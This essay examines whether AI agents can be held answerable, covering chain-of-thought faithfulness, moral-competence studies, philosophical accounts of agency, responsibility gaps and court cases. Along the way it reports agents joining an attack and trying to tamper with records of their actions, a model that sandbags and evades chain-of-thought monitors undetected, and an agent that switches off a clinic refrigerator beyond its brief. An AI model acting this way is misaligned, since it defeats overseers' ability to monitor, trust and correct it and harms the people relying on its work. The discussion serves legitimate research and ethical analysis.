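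Suppose an agent writes that the attack is unethical and then joins it. Three different explanations could fit that record. The agent may have understood a reason to stop and acted against it, like a clerk who knows she ought to leave the plug alone, and it would then be a plausible target for blame. It may have recognised the reason but been unable to act on it, like the clerk with the compulsion, which would make it a much less plausible target. Or it may have learned that people use the word "unethical" in such situations, without the word making any difference to what it did, and it would then hardly be a plausible target at all.

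Researchers could begin to separate what the agents wrote from what moved them by changing the reasons and running the agents again. They could tell some agents that the servers held patients' records, and others that the owner had agreed to the attack. METR couldn't do this because it had no access to the model behind most of the attack. It also had far too much text to read, so it relied heavily on AI analysis, which it describes as often unreliable. Its account of why the agents joined is therefore a good summary of what they wrote, but weaker evidence of what moved them.

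OpenAI claims in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation that used more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity in July.

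This is the company's own assessment, but the improvement may well be real. Even if it is, it doesn't show why Astra held back, since a dog that has learned to leave its master's chops alone also gets fewer complaints. To judge whether Astra can set an end aside *for a reason*, we need to know whether it stops when there is a reason to stop and goes ahead when there isn't, including in situations its training didn't cover.

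### Stated reasons and real ones

The clerk may be wrong about why she pulled the plug and still be answerable for it, so requiring perfect self-knowledge of a machine would be unfair. But if a model's explanations had nothing to do with what it did, asking it for reasons would be pointless.

Many current models write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects the process that actually led to the answer, which it may not. One way to check is to add a hint to the question. Suppose the clinic asks a model which of two refrigerators to buy, and the file includes a note that the manager prefers the second. If the model picks the second only when the note is there, but writes only about energy ratings in its chain of thought, the chain of thought is unfaithful because it omits the note's effect on the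 answer.

The maze experiment suggests that a model's written reasoning sometimes helps to settle what it does. The probe could predict the model's next move 42 per cent of the time from its internal state just before it began to reason, and 66 per cent of the time from its state just after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. So some information about the move was present before the reasoning began, and more was present afterwards. This doesn't show that the reasons the model wrote down were the ones that settled the move.

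Another approach is to change something inside a model and test whether its reports reflect the change. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) describes a study in which Lindsey put the internal pattern for a known concept into a running model, then examined how this affected the model's reports about its own state. This is a little like the experiment with the swapped photographs, except that the experimenter changes the model's internal state rather than what it chose. Lindsey found that models had a limited ability to report on their own states, and that this ability was highly unreliable and depended heavily on context.

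That ability is real, and it matters because a report that sometimes depends on the state it describes isn't mere imitation of how people talk. But an observer usually can't tell which reports are reliable. One agent that discovered the message board in July wrote "OH MY GOD!" A model that has learned from human writing might produce that phrase whether or not it was in any state resembling excitement.

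Developers rely on chains of thought because someone reading them may catch a model misbehaving. *Monitorability* is the extent to which this works. In its statement of 3 September, OpenAI reported that Astra's monitorability was lower than Sol's. Astra could control its chain of thought better and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and sabotage that testers had asked for sometimes went undetected too. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a stronger phrase, "a substantial decrease", from the technical document that accompanied the release.

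OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of Astra hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were more worried about Astra's design than about Astra itself. Astra uses *looped* Transformers, which send information through the same layers more than once, so a model can do more of its work before it writes anything. The experts feared that other companies would take this design further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning.

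A system can have reasons that are hard to monitor. The clerk is just as answerable if she keeps her motives to herself. If Astra withheld a reason because it understood what the reason would reveal, it would be more like the clerk than a model that writes everything down. But it may only have learned that certain sentences lead to trouble, and the less informative its chain of thought becomes, the harder it is to tell which. The July agents were easier to study because they showed little interest in hiding their reasoning, though they tried hard to tamper with the record of their actions. One of them wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR isn't sure why they assumed this.

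### Moral reasons and surface features

A model can give good moral advice without responding to what makes that advice good. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes up a distinction from Haas and colleagues between moral *performance*, producing acceptable answers, and moral *competence*, producing them for appropriate reasons. Tests that score only the answers have what Haas and colleagues call a *facsimile problem*, because a model may copy the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it.

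One way to address this problem is to change details that shouldn't matter. If a model's answer is that letting the vaccines spoil is wrong, that answer should be the same whether the clinic is in Leeds or Lisbon. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports such a test with 1,000 cases and eight models. The models had to identify the morally relevant features of each case, before and after three kinds of morally irrelevant change. The changes often affected how many features a model listed, but the content of the features stayed much the same.

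This is encouraging evidence against the simplest version of the view that models react only to wording. But a model that answered "harm and fairness" to every question would also be perfectly stable. Such a test is better at detecting failure than at certifying success, according to the study itself. A model that tracks moral reasons should change its verdict when relevant details change, as well as keep it when irrelevant ones do.

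Stability can even be misleading. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) studies models trained on rewards they gave their own moral arguments. One test reverses the order of the options in 1,267 scenarios to check whether the verdict stays the same. Other tests check whether the verdicts are any good. One uses 1,391 posts from people asking for everyday advice to measure how readily a model sides with whoever is telling the story. Another uses 709 classical fables, paired with altered versions, to check whether a model finds the right moral. According to the paper's subtitle, the training made models "decisive but pliable". A model like that would give the same answer however the options were ordered, but would go along with whatever the question assumed.

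Who tells the story is a surface feature that shouldn't decide a moral question. People also side with the narrator, especially when the narrator is a friend. It matters more whether they can notice this and correct for it.

Researchers have also looked for the parts of language models that produce moral verdicts. Given "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a model may assign a higher probability to "justified" than to "wrong". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tests 14 models on 73 pairs of sentences that end in "is morally" and 32 purely descriptive pairs. In every model, the researchers could shift the moral answer by copying the output of certain components, called *attention heads*, from one sentence of a pair into the other.

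So these components affect the verdict, and no one has shown a comparable effect for the maze model's map. But a component that shifts the answer might be responding to the moral content of the sentence, to the fact that it calls for a judgment, or just to words like "stealing", so the study adds further controls to separate these possibilities. A component that responded only to the word should treat "stealing medicine" and "stealing second base" alike.

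*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out a different difficulty. The same model can answer from contradictory moral perspectives, with no settled standpoint of its own. An actor can do this too, but he also has his own views outside the role. If a model has no such views, it is hard to say whose moral reasons it tracks, even if each answer is excellent on its own.

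### Dung and Formosa on agency

Some philosophers would say that these experiments start too late, because current AI systems aren't agents at all, let alone moral ones. Two recent accounts reach very different conclusions about this. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, argues that there is no single scale of agency, and assesses systems on five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness*: seeking certain states in many situations and despite disturbances.
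- *Autonomy*: starting its own behaviour, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
- *Efficacy*: affecting the world without someone else's help.
- *Planning*: making decisions that depend on one another over time.
- *Intentionality*: acting for reasons.

A chess engine has a minimal degree of goal-directedness, as every living thing does. Dung reserves a higher degree for systems that predict the outcome of each action and judge its value. The account is useful because a system can rate high on one dimension and low on another. Dung rated language models low on efficacy because they could only produce text for someone else to act on. Agents with tools can now act directly, as the Hugging Face incident showed. The July agents also planned over days, although somebody had to start them.

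Intentionality is the dimension closest to answerability. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons *as* reasons, then endorse or revise them. This resembles what Aquinas and Korsgaard ask for. Dung assumes that intentionality doesn't require consciousness, but calls this assumption controversial and leaves open whether it is true. Dung's examples of beings with at least minimal intentionality are humans and perhaps intelligent animals. So a system could score highly on the other four dimensions even if it made no sense to ask it for a justification.

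Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have even basic agency. They contrast these systems with a bacterium, which keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive. AI systems, they say, work within the rigid limits of objectives that people have programmed into them and can't learn from experience as it happens. Like Dung, they refer to Dennett's intentional stance, but they conclude that the systems' goals are "more apparent than real". Dung thinks a goal is real enough if the stance picks out an objective pattern in the system's behaviour.

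Formosa and colleagues' description fits the agents of 2026 less well than it fitted a chatbot. Nobody programmed an agent to break into Hugging Face, and within days the July agents had developed conventions for asking questions, sharing files and signing messages, although nobody had planned for them to communicate. Formosa and colleagues could reply that the aim of passing the test still came from training. But if having an imposed aim rules out agency, then the bacterium isn't an agent either, because it didn't choose to pursue survival and can't revise that aim.

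They could say instead that the bacterium's goal is its own because the bacterium would die if it stopped pursuing it. Enactivists, who base agency on how living things maintain themselves, hold a view like this. Fourie reports that two of them, Barandiaran and Almendros, conclude for this kind of reason that language models aren't agents. This is a coherent way to use the word "agent", but it doesn't help much with responsibility, because nobody blames the bacterium for an infection even though it counts as an agent, and people do blame companies, which aren't alive.

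Formosa and colleagues are more persuasive about autonomy. They think current AI systems can't examine and revise their basic values, and they compare these systems to people who grew up under strong oppression and absorbed their oppressors' values. The comparison supports the claim that AI systems lack full autonomy, but it counts against the claim that they lack agency, since oppressed people are plainly agents. It also allows that AI systems could change, and Formosa and colleagues think a future system could be a limited kind of moral agent without being conscious.

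### Thermostat, chess engine and AI agent

The table compares three systems. "Pursues a goal" has its thin meaning, which applies to the thermostat. The chess engine is a traditional one that cannot talk.

| Condition | Thermostat | Chess engine | Frontier AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues a goal | Met | Met | Met |
| Represents the end and how the means lead to it | Not met | Met | Disputed |
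| Can set an end aside for a reason | Not met | Not met | Disputed |
| Does so reliably | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Gives the reasons that moved it | Not met | Not met | Disputed |
| Tracks moral reasons | Not met | Not met | Disputed |

The thermostat's dial may represent a temperature, but nothing in the device represents cooling as a way of reaching it. The chess engine meets the second condition only within chess. The AI agent's "not met" rating for reliability is based mainly on the July attack. Unreliability alone wouldn't excuse the agent, because the clerk who gives in to temptation is unreliable too, and people blame her because she could have done better.

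Behavioural tests alone can't settle the disputed cells. Two AI agents might both protect vaccines and insulin but not soft drinks, one because it weighs what the patients would lose and the other because it has learned which kinds of inventory tend to bring a penalty. A better test might separate them, for example by using a medicine new to both, but a sufficiently well-trained imitator could still pass, and a system with real understanding could fail because it misread a label. Looking inside the agents would help if researchers could show that what they found caused the behaviour. But even complete knowledge of the mechanism wouldn't resolve the disagreement between Véliz and Semler, which is about whether anything without feelings could understand a moral reason.

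Fenoglio goes further and argues that no behavioural evidence could show that a system is answerable. On this view, making a commitment means holding a position in a practice where others can challenge you, penalise you and hold you to what you said. In that practice, a model's output is only something for people to assess. The position isn't an ability, so a test of abilities can't detect it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine this position.

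Being answerable involves other people, but being included in the practice of holding one another answerable can't be enough. Otherwise, the medieval court would have made its pig answerable by putting it on trial. People gradually include a child in the practice because of what she proves able to do, which they learn partly by watching her behavior.

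## If the system cannot answer, who does?

On Monday morning the clinic's patients find there are no vaccines and want to know why. They can't wait for philosophers to agree on whether an AI agent could ever be answerable, so they will probably ask the people who built or deployed it. But there is a well-known argument that it may be unfair to hold any of those people responsible.

### The responsibility gap

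Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the usual way of assigning responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. The maker transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes how the machine will behave. The manual can be unwritten, as it is for a candle. Someone who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

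Machines that learn don't fit this scheme. Suppose the lifts in an office tower adjust themselves to the building's traffic, and one day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. She misses a meeting, and her company loses a lot of money. The operator did nothing wrong. The manufacturer can point out that the lifts have changed their own settings since it installed them. The lifts also learn by trial and error, so they have to make some errors in order to learn. Even a proof that waiting times will be as short as possible in the long run wouldn't have helped anyone predict this wait.

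The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it.
2. Nobody has enough control over some of the things that learning machines do.
3. So it is unfair to hold anyone responsible for those things.
4. The machine isn't responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias says little in support of the fourth step, since he is writing about the people involved. He adds that society can't give up these machines, because fixed programs can't do the same work, so the gap will keep growing.

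He doesn't think every loss needs a culprit. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with a 20-minute radio delay, and the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. It isn't obvious why the lift should be more troubling. Perhaps the worry is about how many such accidents there would be. A few are tolerable, but it would be different if nobody were responsible for most of the harm in a hospital or on the roads.

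The second step is open to doubt. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted that the executive would wait half an hour that day, but it could easily have predicted that lifts which learn by trial and error would sometimes leave somebody waiting, and it could have set a maximum wait. Matthias grants in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he calls this a different point. It may be the one that matters to the executive, who wants to know whom to complain to.

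The first step also has a problem. Matthias says that calling someone responsible means either that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that others may properly resent or praise her. It seems unfair to resent someone for what she couldn't control, but Duff's neighbour, who drove into your parked car, owes you an explanation before anyone knows whether he could have avoided it. So the argument may show that sometimes nobody is to blame, but it doesn't show that nobody can be asked for an explanation.

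### Weapons that choose their own targets

The same reasoning matters more when a machine kills people. In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI system. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The system identified them correctly, but perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges, so Sparrow asks whom we should charge when an AI system does it.

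Sparrow first considers whether to blame the programmers. They may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and the more the weapon learns from experience, the less its choices reflect what they put into it. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The officer who sent the weapon out seems a better candidate. Someone who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and we hold him responsible if it does. But Sparrow thinks this comparison fails if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what the weapon does without determining it.

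That leaves the machine, which Sparrow rules out because he thinks nobody can punish something that can't suffer.

Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong. He argues that in a just war someone must be able to take responsibility for the deaths, or else we treat our enemies like vermin. In his view, the dead soldiers' relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. Having a person approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects armies to drop this requirement as battles get faster. Approval may not be enough anyway, because a pilot who fires at an icon that a computer has labelled "enemy" relies on the computer's classification as well as her own judgment.

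Sparrow relies on the principle that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does. He supports this with a comparison to parents, but parents stop answering for their grown-up children because the children can now answer for themselves. Nobody would excuse the parents of the four-year-old just because pulling out the plug was her own idea. The dog had its own ends too, and whoever let it into the room must still answer for what it did. So an agent's autonomy seems to relieve other people of responsibility only if the agent is itself responsible, and Sparrow has just argued that the weapon isn't.

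Sparrow could reply that the officer is responsible for *releasing* the weapon, which is a different act from massacring people who had surrendered. This seems to be the best case for a responsibility gap. Many people may be at fault, but perhaps only for carelessness, while what happened looks like murder. Punishing the officer as a murderer would then be unjust, and punishing him for carelessness might seem far too lenient to the victims' relatives.

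### Doubts about the gap

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is such a gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he argues against both the pessimists who want to halt the development of AI systems and the optimists who want to bridge the gap, because both assume it exists. He sees holding someone responsible as a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies.

Tigard has also written about the fear that technology cuts people off from the world around them, partly because they can't tell why their devices do what they do. He thinks people can stay connected by demanding answers, and that engineers should design some devices, such as robotic assistants, to recognise and respond to these demands. For example, the clinic's AI agent might record why it chose the refrigerator and give those reasons when the manager asks.

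That would be very useful to the manager if the stored grounds were the ones that actually led to the command. But a device can respond to a demand for reasons without being answerable in Angela Smith's sense, which requires that it can reasonably be expected to defend its judgments. The patients would learn what happened but would still need somebody who could tell them whether it should have been allowed.

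Peter Königs is sceptical in a different way. He challenges the pessimists to say exactly when a gap arises, which he thinks they haven't done, and why it would be bad. He tries to defuse two worries, one about the consequences of gaps and one about Sparrow's requirement for a just war.

A surgeon takes care partly because she would feel terrible if she killed someone, and because she could lose her job. A machine that makes the same decisions has nothing to lose, and if nobody behind it does either, one of the usual reasons for being careful is gone. But a society can supply another reason without blaming anyone, for instance by making the owners of such machines pay for any damage the machines cause. So Königs may well be right that a gap in *blame* needn't make the world more dangerous. This doesn't help the soldiers' relatives, though, because a payment doesn't explain why anyone died.

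John Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* is about choices in which every option sacrifices something important, which places a heavy burden on whoever chooses. Handing such a choice to a machine could spare people that burden, but only if they accept that nobody is responsible for the result. A nurse with one dose of vaccine left for two patients might be glad not to decide. But the patient who went without could ask why the clinic had given the decision to a machine, and somebody at the clinic would have to answer.

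Some of this disagreement may come from the term itself. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the current concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two others, *epistemic responsibility gaps* and *control misalignments*. The clinic shows why it helps to separate problems of knowledge from problems of control. The staff might be unable to find out who connected the refrigerator's socket to the agent, a problem that better records would solve. But better records would not help if the staff already knew who did it and knew that nobody on duty that weekend could have stopped the agent.

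### What people at the clinic could be asked

The developer that trained the AI agent, the clinic that installed it, and the user who typed the request also contributed to the loss. We could ask each of them to justify something different.

| | What they could be asked to justify |
|---|---|
| Developer | Letting the agent switch off an appliance without checking what it was for; the tests it ran before release; what it told buyers about the agent's limits |
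| Clinic | Giving the agent control of the refrigerator's socket; having no temperature alarm; leaving nobody in charge over the weekend |
| User | Asking for a lower bill without saying what had to stay on; not looking at what the agent had done before going home |

They only had to foresee that a program with control of the sockets and instructions to save electricity might switch off something important, not that it would switch off this refrigerator on this weekend. Some may have good answers. For example, if the clinic told the user that the agent could only read the meter, she had no reason to mention the refrigerator.

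So there seem to be too many people to ask. Baum and colleagues think this is generally true of AI agents. They say that holding one person more responsible doesn't make everyone else less responsible. The clinic and the developer can each owe the patients a full answer, which leaves only the practical problem of whom to ask first.

They also propose what the *principal*, meaning the person who delegates a task to an AI agent, should do before it starts work. Approving every step would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and reviewing its work afterwards may come too late. So the principal should write out a *normative agenda* with four kinds of content. The practice manager's might look like this:

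- *Purposes*: lower the electricity bill, but not at the expense of patient care.
- *Boundaries*: don't switch off anything in the treatment rooms.
- *Considerations*: medicines can spoil if they get warm, and patients may be relying on them.
- *Escalation triggers*: ask a member of staff before switching off anything that normally runs day and night.

The agenda has to include reasons as well as rules. A rule that protects the vaccine refrigerator doesn't cover a visitor's insulin in the staff kitchen, but the reason for the rule does. Some agents may be unable to use that reason, but the manager can, and she can give it to a patient who asks why the agent had permission to do what it did.

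After each stretch of work, the principal reads the records and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues give the example of an academic whose agent handles her correspondence and turns down meetings, each time for a sensible reason, such as a full diary. Over a week, though, most of the people it turns away are students who wanted supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She cares a great deal about her students and would never have approved of this, but she would not have noticed the problem from any single refusal.

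If something goes wrong, the agenda helps to show who should answer for it. If the manager never mentioned medicines, she has to explain why. If she did and the system failed to act on it, the developer has to explain that failure. It is harder to say who should answer when everybody did everything right. Suppose the manager excluded the refrigerator's socket, but a hidden fault that no reasonable test would have found made the socket report the wrong number.

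Baum and colleagues think the manager still owes the patients an answer. They call this *strict moral answerability* because it doesn't depend on fault. Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and the manager had none to respond to a fault she couldn't have known about. Maximilian Kiener's reply is that she had an earlier opportunity, because she could take precautions against this *type* of harm, and taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against it. She can then justify herself by describing those precautions, and nobody should blame her.

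This seems right, since it would be odd for the manager to tell the patients that the matter had nothing to do with her. But it doesn't give the patients anyone to blame. Someone who thinks Matthias's gap is a gap in blame will say that it is still open, and that Baum and colleagues have found a different kind of responsibility. Baum and colleagues could answer that there shouldn't be anyone to blame in this case, just as there wasn't on Mars.

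In practice, the manager of a small clinic may not have time to write such an agenda, let alone read the records every week. Baum and colleagues admit that the exercise can turn into "oversight theatre", with tidy documents that change nothing. They also limit their account to a single human principal. In the clinic, the manager may have chosen the agent, a contractor may have connected it, and the clerk may have typed the request because her manager told her to, so somebody would first have to decide whose agenda it was.

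Organisations can make it harder or easier to hold people responsible. Schmitz and Bryson, writing about public offices, use the term *ethics sink* for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost between people and machines. They argue that such sinks come from decisions about how to design the technology and the institution, not from AI as such. Software does not automatically keep the records people need to trace a decision, or prevent anyone from altering them later. An office that believes AI systems are bound to be unaccountable may therefore not insist on records, and so end up with a system that really is unaccountable.

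### Courts and legislatures

Courts can't leave a question of responsibility open for as long as philosophers can. The best-known case about a chatbot, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket. Another page of the same website gave the airline's real policy, which didn't allow customers to apply once they had travelled. Air Canada refused to pay the difference in fare.

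The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this. It held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

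The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a chatbot that gives wrong information is a simpler case than an agent that carries out a long task. But the tribunal sensibly asked why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Only the airline could have answered that, and the tribunal found that it hadn't, without needing to work out what the chatbot knew or intended.

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, rules out a more general version of the airline's suggestion. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in their defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

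The statute doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case, and defendants can still bring evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether someone else was partly at fault. If the clinic's patients sued in California, the developer couldn't argue that the agent did it by itself, but it could argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen a socket that reported the wrong number. That argument is close to Matthias's own point about prediction, and under the statute it is still possible that nobody was at fault.

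Public inquiries also put their questions to people. At an Australian parliamentary hearing in October 2026, an OpenAI executive answered for an AI agent's access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. An executive who had no part in what an agent did can still say what the company knew and commit it to acting differently. A transcript of the agent's reasoning might be good evidence at such a hearing, but it wouldn't commit the company to anything.

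None of this proves that AI systems aren't morally responsible, because courts and investigators can have reasons other than moral responsibility for choosing whom to question or charge. For example, a tribunal that wants Moffatt to get his money back will look for a party that can pay him.

### When people blame the machine

Members of the public don't always agree with the courts. Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two experiments with 200 people each. Participants read descriptions, adapted from real cases, of decisions about whether to release defendants on bail. In some, a human made or advised on the decision, and in others an AI system did.

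Participants blamed the AI systems about as much as they blamed humans doing the same task, and judged them about equally responsible for causing what happened. They also expected both to justify their decisions. But they held the humans more responsible in other senses, including those concerning duties and what someone should do in future.

The experiments measured what people think about responsibility, and people can be wrong about it. Ordinary people apparently do blame machines for what they do, but a defender of the sufficiency thesis can't conclude from this alone that the machines are responsible. If the participants had learned that a judge they blamed had been given forged documents, many of them would presumably have withdrawn their blame and thought they had been mistaken about him. They could have been mistaken only if whether he deserves blame depends on something other than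 whether they blame him.

The word "blame" is also ambiguous in a questionnaire. Some participants may have meant only that the AI system caused the outcome, as people do when they blame the brakes for a crash. Others may have been angry with it, and a rating doesn't distinguish the two. The expectation that an AI system should justify its decisions is more interesting, but a person can want a justification from something that can't give one. A defendant in jail, for example, wants to know why he is there whether a person or an AI system made the decision.

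It is reasonable for him to want to know this, and a court that uses such a system should be able to tell him. If the clinic's patients blame the AI agent for what happened to the vaccines, the manager can agree that it switched off the refrigerator, but she will still have to explain why it was able to do that.
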